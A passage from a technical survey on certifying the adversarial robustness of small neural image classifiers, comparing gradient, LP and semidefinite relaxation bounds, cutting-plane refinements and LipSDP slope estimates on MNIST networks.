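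Few other guarantees existed at the time. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an exact verification of a 72-unit network on ten images. The network misclassified six of them at $\epsilon = 0.05$, including four that it misclassified without any perturbation.

### Training against the LP bound

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks against the LP bound instead. They avoided solving a linear program for each image by using a fixed dual solution, which is valid but not always the best. With one hidden layer, this amounts to replacing each ReLU with straight lines.

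Let $[L_j, U_j]$ be the input range of hidden unit $j$ when the attacker may move anywhere in the box around $x$. The unit gets the slope $s_j = 1$ if it is always on in the box, $s_j = 0$ if it is always off, and $s_j = U_j/(U_j - L_j)$ if it can switch. For a unit that can switch, the graph of the ReLU lies between two parallel lines:

$$s_j z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; s_j(z - L_j).$$

The bound uses the upper line where the output weight $v_j$ is positive and the lower line where it is negative. This leaves a linear function of the input, whose maximum over the box follows from the formula for linear classifiers:

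$$f(\tilde{x}) \;\le\; g \cdot x + \epsilon\|g\|_1 + \sum_{\substack{j \text{ can switch}\\ v_j > 0}} v_j s_j |L_j|, \qquad g = \sum_j v_j s_j W_j,$$

where $W_j$ is row $j$ of $W$. (With biases, the formula has further constant terms.)

During training, Wong and Kolter compute this bound for every incorrect class and replace the ordinary margins in the classification loss with the results. The objective is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss of each training image, and an image with a large enough proven lead adds almost nothing to it. The method has to compute separate bounds for each image at every step. Training a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) took about five hours on one graphics processor and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

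Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same shape as the one trained with the certificate penalty. Raghunathan and colleagues tested both networks with both certificates at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Network | PGD error | Certified error, gradient certificate | Certified error, LP certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the gradient-certificate penalty | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained against the LP bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

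Each certificate gives a useful guarantee for the network trained with it and practically none for the other network. Neither network is clearly better. The LP-trained network has the better guarantee, 26% against 35%, but its attack error is worse, and Wong and Kolter add that it also makes more errors on clean images.

The figures vary between tests. In their second 2018 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues used 1,000 test images and found a PGD error of 18% and an LP-certified error of 22% for the LP-trained network. For the network with the gradient penalty, the LP certificate failed on 97% of images. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller mismatch, with the LP certificate failing on 58% of images for the network with the gradient penalty and 18% for the LP-trained one. The direction is the same in all three tests, but the size of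 the effect is less certain than it appears from the 2018 table.

### Why each certificate fails on the other network

The two-unit network from the earlier examples shows both failures, depending on where the image lies.

| Image and limit | True worst case | Gradient certificate | LP certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), ε = 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 3 |
| (−1, 0), ε = 0.4 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |

At $(0,0)$ both units can switch. Each gets the slope 1/2, so $g = (1, 0)$, and the formula gives $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. The gradient certificate is tighter because it takes into account that the two units cannot both push the gradient to its maximum in each direction. At $(-1, 0)$ neither unit can switch on, so the network is constant in the box and the LP certificate is exact. The gradient certificate is loose here because it does not depend on the position of the image.

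The LP certificate therefore depends on how many units can switch. Its bound exceeds the true worst case by at most the sum of

$$v_j\,\frac{U_j |L_j|}{U_j - L_j}$$

over the units that can switch and have positive output weights, because this is the largest gap between the ReLU and the top of its triangle, multiplied by the output weight. If no unit can switch, the bound is exact.

In the second 2018 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues report that for a typical image about 20% of the hidden units switch in the LP-trained network and 75% in the network with the gradient penalty, or about 100 and 375 of 500 units. To illustrate the possible effect on a bound, suppose that every switching unit has an input range from −1 to 1, and that half have an output weight of 0.05 and half −0.05. Each unit with a positive weight can then add at most 0.025 of slack, so the total slack is at most 1.25 in the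 first network and about 4.7 in the second. If the correct class leads by 3, a certificate may still be possible with slack of 1.25, but slack of 4.7 could prevent one.

Training against the LP bound reduces the number of switching units because each one raises the loss. This happened in Wong and Kolter's convolutional network, where only a small share of units in any layer could switch and about 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were always off. Many of the filters had become sparse, and some were all zeros. On this network the fast dual bound was very close to the exact solution of the linear program, much closer than on networks with random weights or ordinary training.

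The gradient penalty requires a small gradient for every activation pattern, regardless of where units switch, so a unit may switch right next to an image as long as the change in slope is modest. The penalty therefore does not discourage networks in which most units switch around most images, and the LP certificate works poorly on such networks.

The LP-trained network has the opposite problem. Its training restricts it only in the boxes around the training images, where most units are fixed. Other combinations of units can produce steep gradients far from any image. These do not weaken the LP certificate, but the gradient certificate has to account for them everywhere.

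So a certified error of 93% or 99% depends on both the network and the certificate. In both cases PGD failed on more than three quarters of the images, and the other certificate proved that most of them were safe.

### What the penalty costs in accuracy

The penalty makes the whole function flatter, including in parts of the input space that contain no digits. This restricts how the network can separate the classes, and its clean error of 4.2% is high for MNIST. Wong and Kolter's convolutional network had a clean error of 1.07% after ordinary training and 1.80% after training against the LP bound.

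A closer comparison is a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which Wong and Kolter trained to recognise human activities from sensor data. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, LP training raised the clean error from 4.95% to 7.80%, but reduced the PGD error from 63.8% to 21.5% and the certified error from 81.6% to 21.9%. After LP training, only 0.4% of the examples withstood the attack but could not be certified. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the clean error rose much more, from 9.4% to 21.7% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

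Accuracy and robustness need not conflict on MNIST at this limit. Maleki and colleagues cite a measured distance of about 0.737 between the closest training images of different digits. Boxes of size 0.1 around two such images are far from touching, so some function classifies every training image correctly throughout its box. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from the shape of the network, the looseness of the bound or the difficulty of the optimisation, and better methods could in principle remove it.

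### Penalties built on other certificates

Hein and Andriushchenko proposed training for a better guarantee slightly earlier, in 2017, with their cross-Lipschitz regulariser. Their guarantee for an image is good if the correct class has a large lead and the gradients of any two class scores differ little throughout a ball around the image. Cross-entropy already increases the lead, so they added a penalty on the squared differences between those gradients at the training points.

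Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty only approximates the guarantee, as Wong and Kolter note, because it uses the gradient at single points, while the guarantee depends on the maximum over a ball. A low penalty therefore doesn't prove robustness, and the guarantee must be computed separately. In their experiments, Hein and Andriushchenko still found that the penalty improved the guarantees and that attackers needed larger perturbations, with about the same accuracy as under other penalties. With the 2018 penalty, the number that training reduces is the certificate itself.

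A later penalty acts on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. In Singla and Feizi (2020), *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, the network must have smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, since a ReLU has no second derivative at zero. With one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives of a score difference $f$ is

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = W^\top \mathrm{diag}\bigl(v_j\,\sigma''(W_j \cdot x)\bigr)\, W.$$

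As in the gradient certificate, the input appears only through the activation function, so one can replace each $\sigma''$ by a free number in its possible range. Raising an entry of the diagonal matrix cannot lower an eigenvalue, so setting every entry to its largest value gives an upper limit $M$ on the curvature, and setting every entry to its smallest gives a lower limit $m$. Each limit requires one eigenvalue computation rather than a semidefinite program.

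To certify an image $x$, Singla and Feizi look for the nearest point at which the two scores are equal, so that $f = 0$. For any number $\eta$, the minimum over all $\tilde{x}$ of

$$\tfrac12|\tilde{x} - x|^2 + \eta f(\tilde{x})$$

is at most half the squared distance to that point, because the second term vanishes there. If $\eta$ lies between $-1/M$ and $-1/m$, the expression is convex and its minimum is easy to compute. Low curvature widens this range and so permits a better bound. The training loss is therefore the cross-entropy plus a constant times the curvature limit.

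On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 1,024 sigmoid units and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a small curvature penalty raised certified accuracy from 54.2% to 83.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 98.1%. When training also used attacked images, certified accuracy reached 95.6%. With two hidden layers, the method certified no images after ordinary training and 88.3% of them with the penalty. These figures are not comparable with those for $\epsilon = 0.1$, which allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 and so permits perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 2.8.

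The same experiments give direct evidence that a penalty can make a certificate tight. When the minimum above falls exactly on the decision boundary, the certified distance equals the true distance. With one hidden layer, this happened for 2% of the test images without the penalty and for 44% with a stronger penalty. The stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 98.3%.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

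Raghunathan and colleagues conclude from their 2018 results that training can produce networks that permit a proof, even though verifying an arbitrary network is hard. They compare this to programming, where verifying an arbitrary program is impossible in general, but programmers can still write programs in a form that permits a proof.

The comparison with LP training qualifies this claim, because a network that is easy to certify with one method can be nearly impossible to certify with another. But the central observation has held up on much larger networks and with much stronger verifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained two seven-layer convolutional networks of the same design on MNIST. The first, trained adversarially, withstood a strong set of attacks at $\epsilon = 0.1$ on 98.97% of the test images,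 but the exact verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second was trained to match the first one's outputs on attacked images, with an added loss from interval bounds. It withstood the attacks on 98.55% of the images, and the same verifier certified 98.53%.

| Network on MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Clean error | Attack error | Certified error |
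|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, gradient-certificate penalty (2018) | 4.2% | 15–16% | 35% |
| Small convolutional network, LP training (2018) | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Seven-layer convolutional network, Melis and colleagues (2026) | 0.75% | 1.45% | 1.47% |

The 35% guarantee is no longer competitive. Convolutional networks improved on it within months, and the gradient certificate could not be applied to them because it works only for networks with one hidden layer. By 2026 progress on this benchmark had nearly stopped. Melis and colleagues improved on the best earlier certified error by 0.01 percentage points. For their network, the attacks and the verifier leave about two of the 10,000 test images undecided, compared with about 2,000 in 2018.

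## A tighter relaxation computed separately for each input

The gradient certificate works only for networks with one hidden layer, and it does not account for where the image lies. In a second paper in 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues removed both limitations by relaxing the network's computation instead of its gradient. Their per-input SDP certificate requires solving a separate semidefinite program for each image and each incorrect class, but it gives useful guarantees even for networks trained without regard to it.

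### The ReLU as three constraints

The equation $z = \max(x, 0)$ holds exactly when

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z - x) = 0.$$

The last constraint forces $z$ to equal either 0 or $x$, and the other two force it to be the larger of these. A limit $l \le x \le u$ on an input is also equivalent to a quadratic constraint, $(x-l)(x-u) \le 0$, or $x^2 \le (l+u)x - lu$.

For a network with one hidden layer, the worst-case margin is therefore the maximum of $v \cdot z$ over all $x$ and $z$ that satisfy

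$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge Wx, \quad z_j^2 = z_j (Wx)_j, \quad x_i^2 \le (l_i + u_i)x_i - l_i u_i,$$

with $l_i$ and $u_i$ at a distance $\epsilon$ on either side of pixel $i$. So far nothing is relaxed. The relaxation then follows the same steps as before, with $y = (1, x, z)$: a matrix $P \succeq 0$ replaces $yy^\top$, without the rank condition.

For the MNIST networks, $P$ again has 1,285 rows, but the program now contains the image and connects each unit's output to its input.

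### The geometry

As before, the entries of $P$ are inner products of vectors. A unit vector $e$ replaces the constant 1, and a vector replaces each $x_i$ and $z_j$, with its component along $e$ representing the original number. In the original problem all the vectors lie along $e$, but the relaxation allows them to point in other directions.

The input limits confine the vector $x_i$ to a ball whose diameter runs from $l_i e$ to $u_i e$. Write $a_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i$ for the vector that enters hidden unit $j$. The constraint $z_j \cdot (z_j - a_j) = 0$ makes $z_j$ perpendicular to $z_j - a_j$. Since the angle in a semicircle is a right angle, $z_j$ lies on a circle with $a_j$ as its diameter (a sphere, in more dimensions). The highest point of this sphere in the direction of $e$ is its centre plus its radius, so

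$$z_j \cdot e \;\le\; \tfrac12\bigl(a_j \cdot e + |a_j|\bigr).$$

If $a_j$ lies along $e$, the right-hand side is exactly $\max(a_j \cdot e, 0)$, the ReLU of the input. Otherwise, the length of $a_j$ exceeds its component along $e$, and the unit's output can be too high. The relaxation is therefore tight when the constraints keep the vectors short relative to their components along $e$.

The relaxation has no such slack at the low end. The sphere passes through both 0 and $a_j$, so the smallest output that the linear constraints permit is the true ReLU value. With one hidden layer, the relaxation can therefore overstate the contributions only of units with positive output weights, for given input vectors.

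### Comparison with the LP certificate

For a single unit with input range $[L, U]$ and input $t$, the per-input SDP gives the upper limit

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(t + \sqrt{(L+U)\,t - LU}\Bigr).$$

This curve meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and bulges upwards in between, whereas the top of the LP certificate's triangle is a straight line between the same two points. The two coincide only when $L = -U$. With $L = -1$, $U = 3$ and $t = 0$, the LP allows outputs up to 0.75 and the SDP allows outputs up to 0.866. The SDP is slightly loose even for a unit whose input cannot change sign: with a range from 0.8 to 1.2 and an input of 1, it allows outputs up to 1.010. For one unit in isolation, the LP is always at least as tight as the SDP, because the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU.

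The advantage of the SDP appears when several units share the same inputs. In the two-unit network, with vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two features, the limits on the two outputs add up to

$$x_1 \cdot e + \tfrac12\bigl(|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|\bigr).$$

At the image $(0,0)$, both vectors have length at most $\epsilon$. The first unit's output is largest when $x_1$ and $x_2$ point the same way, and the second's is largest when they point in opposite directions, so the two can't reach their maximum together. Their total is largest when $x_1$ points along $e$ and $x_2$ is at right angles to it, which gives $(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon \approx 2.414\epsilon$. The LP limits each unit separately, so both can reach $1.5\epsilon$ at $x_1 = \epsilon$, for a total of $3\epsilon$.

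| Network, image and limit | True worst case | Gradient certificate | LP certificate | Per-input SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit network at (0, 0), ε = 1 | 2 | 2.414 | 3 | 2.414 |
| Two-unit network at (1, 0), ε = 0.1 | 2.200 | 2.241 | 2.200 | 2.205 |
| Two-unit network at (−1, 0), ε = 0.4 | 0 | 0.966 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Identical units at 0, ε = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second and third rows no unit can switch, so the LP is exact. The per-input SDP has some slack there, but much less than the gradient certificate. In the last row, which is for the toy network whose two identical units cancel, the SDP does no better than the LP because no constraint makes the vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal when their inputs are equal.

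Neither certificate is therefore better in every case, and running both can certify more images than running either alone. Maleki and Adibi report a test on the network that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained with the gradient penalty. The LP certified 14% of images, the per-input SDP 22%, and the two in sequence 36%, so the two methods certified no images in common. Maleki and Adibi attribute the lack of overlap partly to the solver, which failed to converge on some of the semidefinite programs.

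For large random networks the SDP wins by a wide margin. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units whose input weights are all 1 or −1, chosen at random, and whose output weights are all 1. At $x = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$, they prove that

$$\text{LP} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, md, \qquad \text{SDP} \;\le\; \gamma\,\bigl(m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed constant and the second statement holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-(d+m)}$.

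In the LP, every unit has an input range from $-d$ to $d$, so at $x = 0$ the triangle allows each of the $m$ outputs to be $d/2$. In the SDP, each vector $z_j$ lies on a sphere that passes through the origin and has $a_j$ as a diameter, so $z_j$ is no longer than $a_j$. By the definition of the spectral norm, the squared lengths of the $a_j$ add up to at most $\|W\|_2^2\, d$. Cauchy–Schwarz then limits the total output to $\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{d}\,\|W\|_2$, and the spectral norm of a random sign matrix is of order $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$.

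With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the LP bound is at least 196,000, while the SDP bound is at most about 31,500. When $m$ and $d$ grow together, their ratio grows like $\sqrt d$. Trained networks are not random, and around a real image many units may be unable to switch, so the ratio is a poor guide to any particular classifier. But it does show that treating units separately, as the LP does, can loosen the bound more and more as networks grow.

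### Several layers and the need for intermediate limits

The same three constraints apply to every hidden layer, with the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next, and one large matrix covers all the layers. The semidefinite program is well defined even if only the pixels have explicit limits, but Raghunathan and colleagues found that it left more than 90% of images uncertified without explicit limits on the hidden layers.

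A network that applies a ReLU twice in a row to a number between −1 and 1 shows why. The second ReLU should change nothing, but in the relaxation the first output can be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to $e$. This vector counts as zero, yet its length still allows the second ReLU to output $\frac12(0 + 1) = \frac12$.

The remedy is to compute a range for every hidden unit, for instance by interval arithmetic, and add that range to the program as a quadratic constraint. Here the first output lies between 0 and 1, which gives the constraint $|z|^2 \le z \cdot e$, so $z$ must be the zero vector whenever $z \cdot e = 0$. The constraint lowers the most that the second ReLU can add from 1/2 to 1/8. Narrower ranges would tighten the certificate further, though simple interval arithmetic was enough for the 2018 experiments.

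### Certifying networks trained in other ways

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three MNIST networks on 1,000 random test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Two were the networks with 500 hidden units from the earlier comparison. The third had three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units (the paper counts four layers). The researchers trained it against PGD with perturbations of up to 0.3. None of the training methods used the per-input SDP.

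| Network | PGD error | Certified error, per-input SDP | Certified error, LP | Certified error, gradient certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the gradient penalty | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Trained against the LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Trained against PGD, three hidden layers | 9% | 18% | 100% | – |

The per-input SDP gave the lowest certified error on all three networks, even those trained against one of the other certificates. On the LP-trained network, it improved on the LP certificate by only 20 images in 1,000. The improvement was far larger on the network with the gradient penalty, where the gradient certificate's bound of 35% turned out to be at least 15 percentage points too high. At about the same time, Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake applied an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming to that network and could prove only that the error was at most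 30%.

The third row matters most, because adversarial training gives no certificate and the LP certified nothing. The SDP proved that at least 82% of the images were safe. Another 9% withstood PGD but could not be certified by the SDP. On these images, the correct class's lead after the attack averaged 1.2, compared with 4.5 on certified ones, so the researchers suggested that a stronger attack might succeed on many of them. The next tests show that later relaxations certify most of these images.

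Certifying one image can require solving nine semidefinite programs, each of which took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the LP. This was far too slow to do at every step of training.

### When the relaxation is exact

A relaxation is exact if its solution has rank one, because the solution then corresponds to an actual input and its activations. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) worked out when this happens for a modified attack problem.

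The usual problem asks for the input nearest to $\hat x$ that gives an incorrect class a higher score than the correct one. The successful hidden-layer outputs then fill a half-space. Zhang replaces the half-space with a ball of radius $\rho$ around a target output $\hat z$:

$$\min_x \|x - \hat x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) - \hat z\| \le \rho.$$

The least-squares restriction replaces the half-space in the usual problem with a ball and uses Euclidean distances. If the ball lies inside the half-space, every solution is a successful attack, though not necessarily the nearest attack. As the ball grows and its centre moves away, it fills the half-space and the restricted problem approaches the usual one.

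For a single hidden unit, Zhang gives a complete answer. The relaxation is exact if and only if

$$\rho \ge |\hat z| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho < \frac{\hat z}{1 - \min(0,\, \hat x/\hat z)}.$$

When $\hat x = -1$ and $\hat z = 1$, the relaxation is loose for $1/2 \le \rho < 1$. With $\rho = 0.75$, the output has to reach 0.25, and the nearest input that achieves this is 0.25, at a distance of 1.25. The relaxation gives a distance of 1.15. In vector form, a hyperbola with its axis along $e$ bounds the inputs that can produce an acceptable output. The relaxation is exact when the nearest point on the hyperbola is on this axis. Here the nearest point is off the axis and does not correspond to any real input.

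For one hidden layer, Zhang proves exactness under either of two conditions. One is that the clean input already produces an output within $\rho$ of the target, in which case the distance is zero. The other requires a small ball and a target that is not too far away:

$$\rho < \frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)} \quad\text{and}\quad \|W\hat x - \hat z\|_\infty < \frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty,$$

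where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target.

The second condition is restrictive because it makes the ball so small that every unit must be on at every acceptable output. The network is then linear on all the inputs that matter, so the original problem is already convex. The condition also requires $WW^\top$ to be invertible, which rules out layers with more units than inputs. The theorem therefore does not show that the relaxation solves hard cases exactly, and it does not extend to the usual certification problem. The bound for the two-unit network at $(0,0)$ is 21% too high, even though that network has only one hidden layer. Zhang also reports that the relaxation of the usual attack problem is often loose in practice.

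With several layers, the relaxation is usually loose even for the restricted problem. The output of the last hidden layer must lie in a ball around the target, but the output of the layer before it only has to lie inside a hyperbola. The ball's nearest point to the origin is on the axis, but a hyperbola can have points off the axis that are about equally near, so the solution may well lie off the axis.

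Zhang tested this on 1,000 pairs of MNIST images, using the first image as the clean input and the network's output on the second as the target. On a convolutional network, the relaxation was always exact when the problem involved one layer and never exact when it involved two or more. In an experiment with one hidden layer of 50 units, the solution of a loose relaxation still supplied inputs that fooled the classifier.

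### Cuts that remove false solutions

A cut is an extra constraint that every real activation pattern satisfies but some false solutions violate. The simplest is the top of the LP certificate's triangle. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, added it to the program for every hidden unit. The combined bound is never worse than either the SDP or the LP. In the two-unit network it equals the true worst case at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. At $(0,0)$ it remains at 2.414, because there each unit's output of 1.207 is below the 1.5 that the triangle allows. (They also split the large matrix into one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, which saves time.)

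The reformulation-linearisation technique gives further cuts by multiplying known linear constraints together and rewriting the products in terms of the entries of $P$. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, add such cuts in stages. They report that the share of certified cases rose from 35% to 70% on a network with about 1,000 units, and from 0% to 82% on one with about 10,000.

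Two further methods act directly on the missing rank condition. In a solution of rank one, the entry of $P$ for the square of any combination of variables equals the square of that combination's value. Positive semidefiniteness guarantees only that the entry is at least as large. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, show that the quadratic constraint of each ReLU has at most one negative eigenvalue, so the harmful excess can lie only in the direction of that one eigenvector. If $t$ is the variables' component in this direction and $s$ is the entry for its square, they add the cut

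$$s \le (l + u)\,t - lu,$$

where $l$ and $u$ are limits on $t$. The difference between this line and the parabola $s = t^2$ is at most $(u-l)^2/4$. Splitting the range of $t$ in half therefore reduces the largest possible excess to a quarter, and repeated splitting can in principle make the bound exact.

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023), in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, instead require the excess to be zero in one chosen direction per layer. This condition is not convex, so they approach it through a sequence of convex programs. Each program gives a valid bound, so the method can stop as soon as one certifies the image. None of these bounds is worse than the one from the triangle cuts.

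Both 2023 papers report results for the first 100 MNIST test images. The first three networks below are those from 2018, tested at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The deeper networks use $\epsilon = 0.026$, except the last, which uses $\epsilon = 0.015$.

| Network | Withstand PGD | LP | Plain SDP | SDP with triangle cuts | With eigenvector cuts and splitting | With the iterated rank condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
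| Gradient penalty, 1 hidden layer | 84 | 6 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| LP-trained, 1 hidden layer | 80 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| PGD-trained, 3 hidden layers | 94 | 7 | 82 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 units | 91 | 0 | 52 | 75 | 80 | 83 |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 units | 86 | 1 | 22 | 35 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 hidden layers of 200 units | 96 | 3 | 76 | 92 | 93 | 94 |

For the networks with one hidden layer, the triangle cuts settle every image in the sample. The bound must still exceed the true margin on many of them, but not by enough to prevent a certificate. On the PGD-trained network, the plain SDP left 12 images undecided, and the best methods leave two. Most of the images that looked vulnerable in 2018 were therefore safe, but the relaxation was too loose to certify them.

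Both methods close less of the gap in deeper networks, as Zhang's analysis would suggest. With five hidden layers of 100 units, the triangle cuts close 59% of the gap between the plain SDP and the PGD limit, and the iterated rank condition closes 79%. With eight hidden layers, they close 20% and 39%. β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses linear bounds, certified 69 of the same 100 images, so much of the remaining gap is due to the relaxation rather than the network.

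In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, Ma and Sojoudi (2020) repeatedly add cuts to exclude each loose solution, so the gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Lan and colleagues point out that the method is restricted to small networks because it starts from the large single matrix and then adds many cuts.

### Completely positive and doubly non-negative relaxations

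One can also start from an exact convex problem and relax it as little as possible. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, found such a formulation. They write the input of each ReLU as the difference of two parts:

$$x = \lambda^+ - \lambda^-, \qquad \lambda^+ \ge 0, \quad \lambda^- \ge 0, \quad \lambda^+\lambda^- = 0.$$

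The positive part $\lambda^+$ is the ReLU's output. Non-negative slack variables turn the input limits into equations, so all the unknowns are now non-negative.

Any positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of terms $y_k y_k^\top$. The matrix is completely positive if all the vectors $y_k$ can be chosen with non-negative entries. In the lifted problem, the constraint $\lambda^+\lambda^- = 0$ only requires the sum of $\lambda^+_k \lambda^-_k$ over all the terms to be zero. If the entries can have mixed signs, a product of 1 in one term can cancel a product of −1 in another, although neither term describes a real ReLU. Requiring the matrix to be completely positive makes the formulation exact because it rules out this cancellation, so every term must satisfy the constraint by itself.

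Brown and colleagues state each equation that connects the layers twice, once for the variables and once for their squares. A quantity whose average is $b$ and whose average square is $b^2$ cannot vary, so every term has to satisfy the equation exactly. A solution is then a weighted average of real runs of the network, so its margin cannot exceed that of the best run.

The problem is still hard, because even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The relaxation in the standard hierarchy that takes the least computation requires only that the matrix be doubly non-negative, meaning positive semidefinite with no negative entries. This condition is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with up to four rows, but weaker for larger ones. The doubly non-negative problem is an ordinary semidefinite program with many extra linear constraints.

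The toy network with two identical units shows what these constraints add. Both units receive the same input vector, so $\lambda^+_1 - \lambda^-_1 = \lambda^+_2 - \lambda^-_2$. Let $\delta = \lambda^+_1 - \lambda^+_2$ be the difference between their outputs, which must also equal $\lambda^-_1 - \lambda^-_2$. Multiplying the two expressions for $\delta$ gives

$$|\delta|^2 = (\lambda^+_1 - \lambda^+_2)\cdot(\lambda^-_1 - \lambda^-_2) = -\,\lambda^+_1\cdot\lambda^-_2 \;-\; \lambda^+_2\cdot\lambda^-_1 \;\le\; 0,$$

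because the products within each unit vanish and the remaining ones are non-negative. The outputs are therefore equal and the bound is 0, the true value. The LP, the plain SDP and the SDP with triangle cuts all give 1/2.

In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested the relaxation on small networks with two inputs and random weights, using 100 networks of each shape, and compared its bounds with the exact answers from mixed-integer programming. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two cases, while the plain SDP became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. For the two-unit network, they also plotted the pairs of outputs that each relaxation allows, and the doubly non-negative set was strictly smaller. They cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which removing the non-negativity constraints produced errors of 100 to 10,000 times the true value.

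The many extra constraints make the program hard to solve, so Zhang and colleagues restrict the matrix to rank two and optimise its factors directly. This search can stop at a local optimum, which proves nothing about the network. They therefore look for dual variables that confirm the solution is globally optimal. The search reached the relaxation's global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the shape of the network, and with the check they never mistook another solution for the global optimum. But the check requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. Nobody yet knows whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on trained networks with hundreds of inputs.

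## Later training methods built on semidefinite bounds

The per-input SDP certificate is too slow for training, so most later training methods went back to a global bound on the network's slope, as in the gradient certificate, and extended it to several hidden layers. They usually limit the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel.

### Slope conditions and LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, start from how a hidden unit responds to a change in its input. Suppose the network's input changes by $\delta$. The input to hidden unit $j$ then changes by $a_j = W_j \cdot \delta$ (any bias cancels in the difference), and its output changes by some amount $z_j$. The slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so $z_j$ lies between 0 and $a_j$. This is equivalent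 to

$$z_j(a_j - z_j) \ge 0.$$

The same condition holds for the sigmoid and for tanh, another smooth S-shaped activation.

The network's output changes by $v \cdot z$, and the goal is the smallest $L$ for which $(v\cdot z)^2 \le L^2|\delta|^2$ always holds. The method, LipSDP, gives each slope condition a multiplier $\mu_j \ge 0$ and looks for multipliers that satisfy

$$L^2|\delta|^2 - (v\cdot z)^2 - 2\sum_j \mu_j z_j(W_j\cdot\delta - z_j) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for all } \delta \text{ and } z.$$

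For changes that the network can really produce, the sum is never negative, so the limit on $v \cdot z$ follows. The left-hand side is a sum of products, and it is non-negative for all $\delta$ and $z$ exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite:

$$\begin{pmatrix} L^2 I & -W^\top T \\ -TW & 2T - vv^\top \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(\mu).$$

Since $L^2$ and the multipliers appear linearly, finding the smallest $L^2$ is a semidefinite program.

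For the toy network with two identical units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, setting $L = 1$ and both multipliers to 1 makes the left-hand side of the inequality $(\delta - z_1 - z_2)^2$, so the slope is at most 1. The true slope is 0 and the spectral bound is 2.

LipSDP is never looser than the spectral bound, because setting every multiplier to $|v|^2$ satisfies the inequality with $L = \|W\|_2|v|$. The inequality therefore always has a solution, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes.

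For a deeper network, each hidden unit adds its own slope condition, and one large matrix combines these conditions. If $L$ bounds how fast the whole vector of class scores can change, the difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt2 L\epsilon$. An image therefore has a certificate if the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2 L\epsilon$.

Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds to solve the semidefinite program for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000 units. They also computed a bound for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds.

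### The relaxation behind LipSDP

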